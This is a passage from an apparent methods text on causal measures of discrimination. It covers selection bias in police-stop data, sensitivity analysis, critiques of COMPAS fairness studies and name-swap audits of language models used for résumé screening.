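The officers arrest 50 of the 200 minority men they stop, or 25%, and 40 of the 100 white men they stop, or 40%. If the 200 stopped minority men had been white, officers would have stopped only the 100 serious offenders and arrested 40 of them. The counterfactual arrest rate is 20%, so the ETT for these men is 25% − 20% = +5 points. A researcher who has only the stop records would instead find a difference of 25% − 40% = −15 points and might conclude that the police are biased against white men.

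Knox and colleagues derive a general correction. Let M=1 mark a stop, and let ρ be the share of stopped minority civilians whom officers would not have stopped had they been white. As white people, this share would have had no chance of arrest, and the rest would have had the rate of the white people who were actually stopped:

P(Y_a0=1 | a1, M=1) = (1 − ρ) · P(Y=1 | a0, M=1) + ρ · 0.

Subtracting this from the observed rate gives

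ETT among the stopped = P(Y=1 | a1, M=1) − P(Y=1 | a0, M=1) + ρ · P(Y=1 | a0, M=1).

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the formula gives −15 + 0.5 × 40 = +5 points. Knox and colleagues developed the formula for police use of force, but it also applies to arrests that can happen only after a recorded stop. It assumes that officers never stop someone only because he is white, and that race is effectively random among encounters with the same recorded circumstances.

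ρ cannot be calculated from the stop records. Knox and colleagues used earlier research on New York to estimate it at about a third. If officers arrested a fifth of the white men they stopped in 2014, a ρ of 0.32 would add 6.4 percentage points to the ETT. The effect of race could therefore be considerable even if the FACT estimate is near zero.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that the problem depends on whose decision a researcher is studying. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so it is part of the background to the charging decision. Gaebler and colleagues therefore ask how the charging decisions for people already arrested would change if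 the report described them as being of another race.

This effect can be estimated from arrest records alone under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the race listed in the report must be unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make if the report listed one race or the other. This is plausible if the researcher has all the information the prosecutor saw. Gaebler and colleagues add that every starting point involves some earlier selection, since even the people an officer sees on the street depend on where the officer chose to patrol.

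In the example with 2,000 men, race makes no difference once an officer has stopped someone, so the effect Gaebler and colleagues have in mind is zero. The ETT of +5 points comes entirely from the decision to stop. The raw difference of −15 points is a wrong estimate of both effects. A researcher who knew how serious each man's conduct was could compare the serious cases and correctly find no effect on arrests, but would have no white men to compare for minor conduct.

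Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a rejoinder to early drafts of that paper, that subset ignorability would hold in policing only by coincidence. Even if an experiment could assign civilians to encounters at random, biased stops would leave a mixture of jaywalkers and assailants in one group and only assailants in the other. The groups would be comparable only if officers treated jaywalkers and assailants equally harshly. In the example, the arrest rates of 10% and 40% would have to be equal.

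In the revised version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues narrow the disagreement by acknowledging that discrimination is hard to measure when one person makes both decisions, as when an officer stops someone and then uses force. In the New York arrests, one officer usually makes both decisions. The reply is therefore a good defence of research on prosecutors but a much weaker defence of the FACT analysis.

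Even a correct ETT among stopped people can mislead. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) show in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* that the ETT can be positive when the police discriminate on average against white people, both in stops and in what follows a stop. This is because the ETT averages over stops of minority civilians, which include stops that happened only because of race but cannot include encounters in which an officer would have stopped only a white person.

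Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the risks over all encounters instead. Their causal risk ratio is the ratio of the two groups' rates among stopped people, multiplied by a correction:

(odds that a stopped person is from the minority) / (odds that a person in any encounter is from the minority).

In the example, the ratio of minority to white arrest rates among stopped men is 25/40 = 0.625. Minority men outnumber white men two to one among those stopped, but the two groups have equal numbers of encounters, so the correction factor is 2 and the causal risk ratio is 1.25. This matches the ratio of 50 arrests of minority men to 40 of white men. For police violence in New York, Zhao and colleagues find that ignoring selection may understate the effect of race by a factor of 10 or more.

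The denominator is the weak point, because nobody records encounters that do not lead to a stop. Zhao and colleagues use surveys of the population and of contacts with the police instead. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of population figures, since police often stop people who live elsewhere. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, use data from Chicago and Seattle to infer the racial composition of the unrecorded group from differences in how strictly individual officers enforce the law.

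### How much hidden confounding would change the result

Matching can only balance recorded characteristics. Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a significant result. Take two people, i and j, with the same recorded characteristics, and let π be the probability that a person belongs to the group under study once the hidden factor is also taken into account. The analysis assumes that their odds differ by a factor of at most Γ (gamma):

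1/Γ ≤ [π_i/(1 − π_i)] / [π_j/(1 − π_j)] ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a hidden factor can make one member of a pair twice as likely as the other to be the woman. For each value of Γ, the researcher calculates the largest p-value that such a factor could produce if sex had no effect.

Suppose that exactly one person earns over $50,000 in each of 100 matched pairs, and that in 70 of them it is the man. If sex has no effect and Γ is 1, each pair is like a coin toss, and the probability of 70 or more men is about 1 in 25,000. If Γ is 1.5, the probability that the man is the higher earner could be up to 1.5/2.5 = 60%, which would raise the probability of 70 or more to about 2.5%. If Γ is 2, the probability of 70 or more could be over 25%. The result remains significant at the 5% level until Γ reaches about 1.6.

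Khademi and colleagues tried values of Γ up to 10. For incomes, the full-matching result remained significant up to 4.5, and the results from the other methods remained significant at every value tried. A hidden factor would have to be very unevenly distributed between otherwise similar women and men, and closely related to income, to account for the whole difference. This is evidence that missing variables do not fully explain the income difference. It does not rule out a smaller bias in the estimate or show whether occupation is a mediator.

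Their results for arrests are harder to interpret. They report that two of the four estimates are robust at every value of Γ tested, and the other two up to 8.5 and 3. But none of the four was significant even before allowing for hidden confounding, and the largest possible p-value can only rise as Γ increases, so none could lose significance at a higher Γ. The software may have tested the matched outcomes directly instead of the regression coefficients, which could explain the thresholds of 8.5 and 3. When a result is not significant, it is more useful to ask how much hidden confounding could be masking a real effect. A little might be enough for the Mahalanobis estimate, which has a p-value of 0.078.

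In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) combined Rosenbaum's method with the correction for unrecorded encounters. They studied the use of force in New York stops of males aged 17 to 26 between 2003 and 2013. They compared encounters in the same precinct, and where possible on the same beat, at similar times and in similar settings. For each assumed level of discrimination in stops, they added the corresponding number of white civilians whom officers had let pass, counting each as an encounter without force. They then tested how much the odds of meeting a minority civilian would have to vary between similar encounters to explain the remaining difference in the use of force.

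Officers used force against minority civilians 2.3 percentage points more often than against white civilians. If there was no discrimination in stops, this difference is no longer significant at a Γ of only 1.06. If officers would not have stopped about a third of the minority civilians had they been white, it remains significant until Γ reaches 1.33. Even that is a small departure from equal odds, equivalent to one encounter having a 50% chance of involving a minority civilian and a similar encounter having a 57% chance.

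Such differences could easily arise from where officers choose to walk. Leavitt and colleagues calculate from census data that 77% of the encounters took place in areas whose blocks differ enough in racial composition to produce differences of this size. They do not know whether officers patrol in this way. They also warn against reading the loss of statistical significance as evidence of fair treatment, since most of the values that remain plausible mean more force against minority civilians.

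## COMPAS recidivism scores

Arrests are also used in the risk scores that American courts consult to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The most studied of these is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program from Northpointe, now Equivant. It rates defendants from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Judges consider such ratings when setting bail and sometimes when sentencing.

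In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the COMPAS scores and criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones as higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones as lower-risk. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the same files, which list each person's race, sex, age, prior offences, current charge and score.

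*Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim's companion to their paper on direct and indirect effects, contains the usual causal graph for these data. In this graph, race influences prior offences, and both may influence the score. Age and sex also influence the score and are associated with race for reasons that are not specified in the graph. Here a1 stands for Black defendants and a0 for the comparison group, which is white defendants in some studies and everyone else in others. A high score is undesirable, so a positive ETT is bad for Black defendants.

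### Running the program again

An auditor who can run a classifier can measure part of the effect of race exactly by changing only the race in each Black defendant's file and running the classifier again. Hidden confounders cannot distort this measurement because the auditor controls the input. If race is not an input, the measured effect is zero for every defendant.

The ETT can still be far from zero. Suppose a program rates everyone with more than two prior offences as high-risk, and 60% of Black defendants have that many. Changing the race in their files would not change their ratings. But some of their offences may be on record only because police stopped them when they would not have stopped a white person. If a quarter of those rated high-risk would have had two offences or fewer had they been white, and no Black defendant would have had more offences, only 45% of the group would have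 been rated high-risk, making the ETT +15 percentage points.

To separate the two tasks, let f(a, w, z) be the probability that the program gives a high rating to someone with race a, prior offences w, and age and sex z. The counterfactual rate is

P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) = Σ f(a0, w, z) · P(W_a0=w, z | a1),

where the sum runs over all values of w and z, and W_a0 is the record a person would have had with race a0. The auditor gets the first factor by running the program. The second describes the records that Black defendants would have had if they had been white, and no amount of access to the program reveals it. It depends on how police, prosecutors and courts behave, so it needs a causal model of the world outside the program.

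Researchers cannot run COMPAS, so they have to estimate even the first factor from published scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, note that the formula is a trade secret, although it is known to resemble logistic regression. This secrecy makes "direct effects" in the COMPAS literature hard to interpret. If Black and white defendants with the same recorded history get different scores, the program may be using race or something that ProPublica's files leave out.

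### Hidden common causes

Gaps in the files matter if they violate Shpitser and Pearl's condition for identifying the ETT. On the graph, a two-headed arrow joins any two variables that share a hidden cause. The condition requires that no chain of these arrows lead from race to any variable that race directly influences on the way to the score.

In the usual COMPAS graph, a two-headed arrow joins race to age and sex. Race does not influence age or sex, and no two-headed arrows connect them to other variables, so adjusting for age and sex gives the ETT. The table shows the effect of adding one more hidden cause.

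| Variables that share the extra hidden cause | Can the data identify the ETT? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences and score | yes | no chain connects race to either |
| Race and prior offences | no | race influences prior offences |
| Age and prior offences | no | a chain runs from race through age to prior offences |
| Race and score, if race influences the score directly | no | the chain reaches the score |
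| Race and score, if race influences the score only through prior offences | yes | the chain does not reach prior offences |

Neighborhood may or may not be one of these hidden causes. If a person's race influences where they live, neighborhood is a mediator, and the files can omit it without harm because the ETT includes every causal path from race to score. If birthplace accounts for both race and later arrests, neighborhood is a hidden confounder of race and prior offences, and the data cannot identify the ETT.

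The last row of the table is surprising, because race and the score have a hidden common cause and the ETT is still identifiable. Leaving out age and sex, Shpitser and Pearl derive the formula

P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) = Σ_w P(Ŷ=1 | a1, w) · P(w | a0).

This reverses the adjustment formula by weighting the Black defendants' own rates of high scores by the white defendants' prior offences. Suppose 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants have more than two prior offences. Among Black defendants, 70% of those with more than two and 30% of the rest score high. Their actual rate of high scores is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. If they had been white, it would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%, so the ETT is +8 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the white defendants' scores, so it isn't affected by the hidden factor that makes them a poor comparison.

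The total effect can be identifiable when the ETT is not. In Shpitser and Pearl's example, a recorded variable S influences a second variable, which influences the treatment, which influences the outcome. One hidden factor affects both S and the treatment, and another affects both S and the outcome. These hidden factors link the treatment to the outcome through S, so the condition for identifying the ETT fails. The total effect concerns what would happen if everyone had the same treatment, however they got their actual one, whereas the ETT is restricted to people who actually had a particular treatment. Knowing which treatment they had gives information about S, and through S about the hidden factor that affects their outcome.

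This can happen only if the attribute has at least three values. Suppose a third of defendants are Black, a third Hispanic and a third white, that 24% of the white defendants score high, and that 30% of all defendants would score high if everyone were white. The percentages of Black and Hispanic defendants who would score high if they were white must then add up to 66%. They could be 40% for Black defendants and 26% for Hispanic defendants, or the reverse. If 45% of Black defendants actually score high, their ETT is +5 points in the first case and +19 in the second.

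### Combining records with an experiment

With two values there is only one unknown. As in the screening example, the rate for everyone as a0 is a weighted average of the unknown rate and the comparison group's observed rate. Solving for the unknown rate gives

P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) = [P(Ŷ_a0=1) − P(Ŷ=1, a0)] / P(a1).

Here P(Ŷ=1, a0) is the share of all defendants who are a0 and actually score high. Records supply every term on the right-hand side except P(Ŷ_a0=1). Measuring that term would require an experiment that set race to a0 for a random sample of all defendants. No one can change a person's race and upbringing, but if a human assessor scores defendants from their files, a researcher could change the race stated in each file. The result would be an ETT for stated race, with the person's record unchanged.

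In the data that Rho and colleagues use, 48.9% of Black defendants score above 5, compared with about 23.5% of other defendants. Suppose that half of all defendants are Black, and that an experiment found that 30% of everyone would score above 5 if nobody were Black. The Black defendants' counterfactual rate would be (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.235) / 0.5 = 36.5%, and their ETT would be +12.4 points. An experimental result below 11.75% or above 61.75% would imply a counterfactual rate below 0% or above 100%, so either the experiment or the records would have to be wrong.

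### Bounds without an experiment

Without an experiment or any causal assumptions, the counterfactual rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The ETT for Black defendants therefore lies between

48.9% − 100% = −51.1 points and 48.9% − 0% = +48.9 points.

This interval is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, however many defendants are in the files.

Two modest assumptions together narrow the possible range of the ETT considerably, to between 0 and +25.4 percentage points. If being Black never prevents anyone from getting a high score, the ETT cannot be negative. If Black defendants, had they not been Black, would still have scored high at least as often as the other defendants do, their counterfactual rate is at least 23.5%, so the ETT is at most +25.4 points.

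The second assumption is doubtful if police arrest Black people for minor conduct that they overlook in others, as in the example of police stops. In that case, Black defendants might have scored lower than the other defendants do if they had not been Black, and their ETT would be larger than the raw gap.

Rho and colleagues use a causal graph to narrow the bounds. A program first lists the graphs compatible with the patterns of statistical independence in the data. They then rule out graphs that conflict with background knowledge, such as those in which a criminal charge influences a person's race. Hidden causes could take infinitely many forms, but they prove that when the recorded variables have finitely many values, hidden variables with a limited number of values can represent all the possibilities. For race, 17 values are enough. A sampling algorithm then draws 4,000 models that fit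 the data, calculates the effects in each, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results.

The table gives their results in percentage points, with signs converted where necessary. The outcome is a score above 5.

| Group under study | Comparison group | Parity gap | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | all others | +25.4 | 0 | 0 | +23.5 to +27.7 |
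| Defendants over 30 | under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to +31.6 |
| Men | women | +6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to +16.6 | −12.8 to +15.2 |

For age, the ranges for both effects lie below zero, which suggests that being over 30 affects older defendants' scores. The range for sex includes both positive and negative values, so the direction of that effect is uncertain.

In the final graph, only hidden common causes connect race to the other variables, so race has no effect on any of them and its ETT is zero whatever the COMPAS scores are. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, but this follows from the graph alone. The graph is also questionable, because their own introductory example includes an arrow from race to prior offences, on the grounds that racial bias may lead a judge to treat the same act more strictly.

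They also describe the spurious gap as how much a non-Black person's chance of a high score would rise if that person had been Black. Their formula does not support this reading. It compares Black defendants with others as if everyone in both groups were non-Black, and in their graph, changing someone's race would leave the score unchanged. Their better argument for caring about the spurious gap is that a program might infer a person's neighborhood from its inputs and penalise Black defendants that way.

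The ranges for age and sex also call for caution, because a 95% range can leave out values that the data allow. When data cannot identify an effect, many models fit equally well, and the sampling algorithm's starting assumptions influence how often it draws each kind of model. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the true bounds.

### Other estimates from the same records

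Studies that let race influence prior offences reach very different conclusions. In *CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 paper on a software package for causal fairness measures, Mahajan trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data with race as an input and age and sex as confounders. The model's high-risk rate was 32.6 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Mahajan attributes 15.4 points to a direct effect, 7.1 to an indirect effect through prior offences and 10.1 to a spurious gap. The implied ETT is +22.5 points, about two thirds of the gap, compared with zero for Rho and colleagues. These figures describe Mahajan's model, and COMPAS itself may respond to race differently or not at all.

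*Causal Fairness Analysis* compares non-white with white defendants and reports an indirect effect of 5.3 points (±0.4). This is how much non-white defendants' juvenile offences, prior offences and charges raise their rate, compared with the records they would have had if they were white. The spurious part is 4.3 points (±0.9). This is a different quantity from the spurious gap in the table above, because it compares the two groups as if everyone were non-white, while the table sets everyone to the comparison value.

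Plečko and Bareinboim then imagine a judge who lets the program use age, prior offences and the current charge, but not sex or juvenile offences. The spurious and indirect effects are not detailed enough to apply this ruling, because the first mixes age with sex and the second mixes juvenile offences with adult ones. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim also find a direct effect of race in Northpointe's own predictions, which again could reflect inputs missing from the files.

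Khademi and Honavar (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, applied the matching method from the census and policing studies to 3,373 defendants with COMPAS scores for violent reoffending. They matched 1,893 Black defendants with similar white ones. With full matching, Black defendants' odds of being predicted to reoffend were 1.87 times those of white defendants, with a 95% interval of 1.21 to 2.89. Nearest-neighbor matching gave an odds ratio of 2.08. The two methods that use a caliper, which rules out poor matches, gave odds ratios of 1.29 and 1.39, neither statistically significant.

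Khademi and Honavar suspect that the caliper discarded important data. Their figures do not support this, because all four methods kept the same number of Black defendants and the caliper versions used more white defendants than nearest-neighbor matching did. The four intervals also overlap widely, so chance could explain the differences. All the estimates have the same sign but, like those for census incomes, are closer to direct effects than to the ETT.

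Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used the same approach alongside two other causal methods. They concluded that Black defendants' risk scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of other people with similar characteristics, and Hispanic defendants' scores are 5% to 9% higher. These comparisons also hold criminal history constant, so they leave out any effect of race on that history.

### Errors among people who did not reoffend

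ProPublica's complaint was about mistakes, but the ETT does not measure whether predictions were correct. The ETT averages over all Black defendants, while the false positive rate averages only over those who did not reoffend. Equalized odds, which requires equal error rates, has the same weakness as the parity gap because it does not distinguish between the causes of a difference.

Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate this with an extreme case in which race, prior offences and a demographic characteristic always coincide. One classifier uses only race, another only prior offences, and a third only the demographic characteristic. All three make the same errors, but only the first discriminates directly.

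To tell such cases apart, Zhang and Bareinboim hold the true outcome fixed as well. For a white defendant who did not reoffend, they consider what the prediction would have been if this person had been Black and still had not reoffended. If the record and demographic characteristics stay the same, any change in the prediction is a direct effect. If only the record changes, to the one this person would have had as a Black non-reoffender, the change in the prediction is an indirect effect. The spurious effect is the difference in predictions between Black and white non-reoffenders if all of them had been white. They prove that the gap in error rates is always a combination of these three effects.

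Estimating the parts is harder than estimating the ETT, because prior offences influence reoffending. Selecting people by outcome creates associations between their characteristics that do not exist among defendants in general. For example, someone with a long record who does not reoffend probably has some other advantage, such as a steady job. Adjusting for age and sex does not remove the link between prior offences and the outcome, so the three parts cannot be estimated for a classifier that uses prior offences. Zhang and Bareinboim solve this by training a classifier that does not use them.

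| Classifier trained on the COMPAS data | Uses prior offences? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | yes | 74.6% |
| False positive rates nearly equal | yes | 73.7% |
| Direct effect on false positives nearly zero | no | 72.1% |

Equalising the error rates reduced accuracy less, but it may not have removed direct discrimination. In a simulation where Zhang and Bareinboim could calculate every effect, halving the gap in false positive rates increased the direct effect from 38.1 to 62.0 points. The classifier had narrowed the overall gap by making its component effects offset each other.

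### Training a classifier to have a zero ETT

An engineer can add the ETT criterion to training in a similar way. The program chooses the function f that makes the fewest errors, subject to the condition that the ETT is zero or below some small limit. If age and sex are the only confounders, the condition for a zero ETT is

Σ [f(a1, w, z) · P(w | a1, z) − f(a0, w, z) · P(w | a0, z)] · P(z | a1) = 0.

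The engineer estimates the probabilities from data before training starts, so only f varies during training. The condition is then a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs, which standard optimisation methods can handle. Its reliability depends on the causal graph. Under Rho and colleagues' graph for race, the ETT is zero for any classifier that does not use race, so the condition would not change such a classifier.

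This example shows a possible drawback of the condition. Suppose 60 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants have long records, race influences records, and nothing confounds the two. Police later rearrest 60% of the people with long records and 30% of those with short ones, regardless of race.

| Rule | Black defendants rated high-risk | White defendants rated high-risk | ETT in points | Correct predictions |
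|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long record means high risk | 60 | 40 | +20 | 65% |
| Same, but 20 Black defendants with long records get a low rating | 40 | 40 | 0 | 63% |
| Nobody is high-risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55% |

The second rule is the most accurate one with a zero ETT, but it has to use race. Its direct effect of −20 points offsets the indirect effect of +20 through people's records. A classifier that may not use race can make the ETT zero only by ignoring records too, and its most accurate option is then to rate nobody as high-risk. Most of the loss of accuracy in this example therefore comes from forbidding the use of race while also requiring a zero ETT.

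*Causal Fairness Analysis* proposes constraining the direct, indirect and spurious effects separately, which would rule out the offsetting that the second rule allows. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, for almost all linear models of their standard type, the most accurate predictor with a parity gap of zero still has at least one nonzero effect. They also tested three existing methods for closing the gap on the COMPAS data. All three shrank the gap substantially but did not reliably remove the separate effects.

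*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) reports that on the COMPAS data, removing the indirect effect lowers AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks reoffenders above non-reoffenders, by about 12%. Removing the spurious effect lowers it by about 6%, and removing the direct effect barely lowers it. This fits the example, where records make the predictions accurate.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that such losses in accuracy are overstated. They trained classifiers to satisfy demographic parity, which is equivalent to an ETT of zero if race has no causes and there is no selection bias. The model with almost no gap between groups was 30.9% less accurate for Black defendants, and 4.5% less accurate for everyone else, than the most accurate model. But accuracy was measured against rearrests, because the data don't show reoffending that didn't lead to an arrest. If police are quicker to arrest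 Black people, a model that predicts fewer rearrests among them may better predict who commits crimes.

Suppose, in the example, that only 45% of the Black defendants with long records reoffend, but wrongful arrests raise the recorded figure to 60%. Giving 20 of them a low rating reduces the number of correct predictions by four according to the records, but increases it by two according to their actual conduct, because 11 of the 20 do not reoffend and 9 do.

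The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how biased the arrest records are. The COMPAS files cannot be used to measure that bias because they omit crimes that did not lead to an arrest. If the true figure in the example were 55% instead of 45%, the low ratings would still result in two fewer correct predictions.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also found that training can widen a disparity. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high-risk in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on that data. They attribute the increase to optimizing the model for accuracy on a biased outcome. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no ratings can also widen a disparity, even when the records are accurate. In the example, police rearrest 48% of the Black defendants and 42% of the white ones, a difference of 6 points. The most accurate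 rule rates 60% of the Black defendants and 40% of the white ones as high-risk, a difference of 20 points, because it gives that rating to everyone with a 60% chance of rearrest and no one with a 30% chance.

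## Résumé screening by language models

An employer can screen applicants with a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written requests. Researchers cannot run COMPAS, but they can send the same language model a résumé twice under different names. Comparing the responses shows the effect of the name, but not how the résumé itself would have differed if the applicant's race or sex had been different.

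### One résumé under two names

The method comes from experiments on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half of the résumés distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, so the two sets were otherwise alike on average. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points.

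An employer would notice two copies of the same résumé, so an auditor can send only one and never sees the decision on the other. A language model can read each copy in a separate session, so the auditor sees both decisions and does not have to estimate either.

Let r be the content of a résumé, n1 a Black name and n0 a white name, and let f(n, r) be the probability that the model accepts the résumé under that name. If q(r) is the share of the auditor's résumés that have content r, the audit measures

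Σ_r [f(n1, r) − f(n0, r)] · q(r).

This is the direct effect of the name, averaged over the résumés the auditor chose. It is an effect on the treated only if those résumés come from real Black applicants, so that q(r) equals P(r | a1). Even then it leaves out any effect of race on what the résumés contain. If race reaches the model only through the name and the content, the full ETT is

Σ_r f(n1, r) · P(r | a1) − Σ_r f(n0, r) · P(R_a0=r | a1),

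where R_a0 is the résumé a person would have had with the other attribute value.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates can show how much this matters. They wrote weaker and stronger résumés in about equal numbers.

| Résumés | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% | −2.31 |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% | −4.09 |

Suppose that 80% of the Black people who really apply for these jobs have weaker résumés. The effect of the names on them is

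0.8 × (−2.31) + 0.2 × (−4.09) = −2.67 points,

instead of −3.20. Suppose also that only half of them would have had weaker résumés if they had been white, because they would have had better schools and first jobs. Their callback rate would then have been 0.5 × 8.50% + 0.5 × 10.79% = 9.645%. Their actual rate is 0.8 × 6.19% + 0.2 × 6.70% = 6.292%, so the ETT is −3.35 points. The additional −0.69 points is an indirect effect that swapping names cannot detect. (The difference between −2.31 and −4.09 could easily be due to chance, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a finding about Boston and Chicago.)

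The choice of résumés can reverse an audit's result. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, argues that paired tests can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does, depending on how employers judge qualities that the auditor does not record. Suppose an employer requires a productivity of 60 and thinks people with a weak résumé average 50, whatever their race. If the employer believes that productivity has a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 5 in the other, it will expect 16% of the first group to meet the standard but only 2% of the second. For a strong résumé with an average of 70, the figures are 84% and 98%, so the second group now has the advantage. Neumark (2010), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, shows how to correct for such differences when the résumés vary in ways that affect hiring. The problem does not invalidate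 the measured effect of the names for the résumés in the audit, but the effect may differ for stronger or weaker ones.

### Real applicants and realistic résumés

The audit closest to an ETT is *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), which used the résumés and video interviews of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Of the applicants, 67% were women and 45% were Black. The researchers changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Eight models then rated the versions from 1 to 5, generally scoring women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

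These averages cover all 801 people. The researchers also recorded each applicant's apparent race and sex from the videos, so averaging over only the Black applicants would give the direct effect of the names on that group, but not the full ETT. To keep other details from contradicting the new names, the researchers replaced each applicant's college with one chosen at random from three Texas universities and removed mentions of spouses and children. Race or sex may have influenced some of these details. Gaebler and colleagues also point out that a system that deleted all names before rating anyone would pass their test but could still disadvantage a group through the rest of the application.

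To include effects that pass through a résumé's content, an auditor needs résumés whose content differs between groups as it does in the population. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 such résumés for five occupations, using American survey data on workers' education, experience and place of residence. They estimated how much sex and race affected the models' scores directly, through qualifications, and through names and addresses. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, the direct and indirect effects largely cancelled each other out, as in the earlier example of women with more degrees.

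Some of their direct effects are hard to interpret. Of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not state or show the applicant's sex or race, 49 had a significant direct effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred the attribute from details such as names, but an effect through names is indirect in their causal graph. They grouped detailed variables into broader categories before estimating the effects, so the direct effect may include the effects of name details that the categories lost. Their totals also average over both sexes or races, so they are total effects rather than ETTs.

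### Models that favor Black and female applicants

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of invented profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in each pair differed only in the candidate's name. They asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview.

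The table gives results for five of the models, converted so that a negative number means Black or female names did worse.

| Model | Effect of a Black name, in points | Effect of a woman's name, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +1.04 | +2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.67 | +0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | +0.37 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.14 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |

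GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favored white or male names. The largest effects in the other direction were 3.01 points in favor of Black names (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.80 points in favor of women's names (Claude 3 Haiku). Four of the 13 later models showed no significant effect of race.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make later models behave better first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but the evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. GPT-3.5 also favored women and minority applicants in the audit of Texas teachers. The studies may have used different versions of the model, but they also used different résumés and questions, so a model's age may not determine the direction of its bias.

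Because the audit records the decisions on both profiles in each pair, it shows which pairs received different answers as well as the average effect. With ordinary hiring records, as in the example with 24 applicants, nobody could tell which decisions depended on the attribute. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named profile in 953 pairs and only the Black-named profile in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers within 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, five times its average effect. Some of these differences may not be due to race, since two white names might also produce different answers.

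For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, almost exactly the effect for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues call the model's effect larger because they compare it with a within-employer figure of 1.6 points. Men and women received replies equally often on average, but some companies favored men and others women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. An average over many models could hide opposite biases in the same way.

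A name can also suggest class or age. To check for class, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared names by the education of the mothers of people who have them, and found little relationship with callbacks. They took both lists of names from babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, so the names suggest people of similar ages. They also warn that many African-Americans do not have such distinctive names. The ETT concerns the names that applicants really have, so if a model responds only to distinctive names, an audit that uses only those names will exaggerate the effect on Black applicants as a group.

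### Stating race, sex and education

An auditor can avoid ambiguous names by stating race and sex outright. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, October 2026) reports ratings by 18 models from 12 groups of developers. In the hiring test, all applicants applied to be operations manager of a logistics company and had eight years of experience and strong performance reviews. They differed only in race, sex, age, citizenship and whether they had a degree. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times on a scale from 0 to 100.

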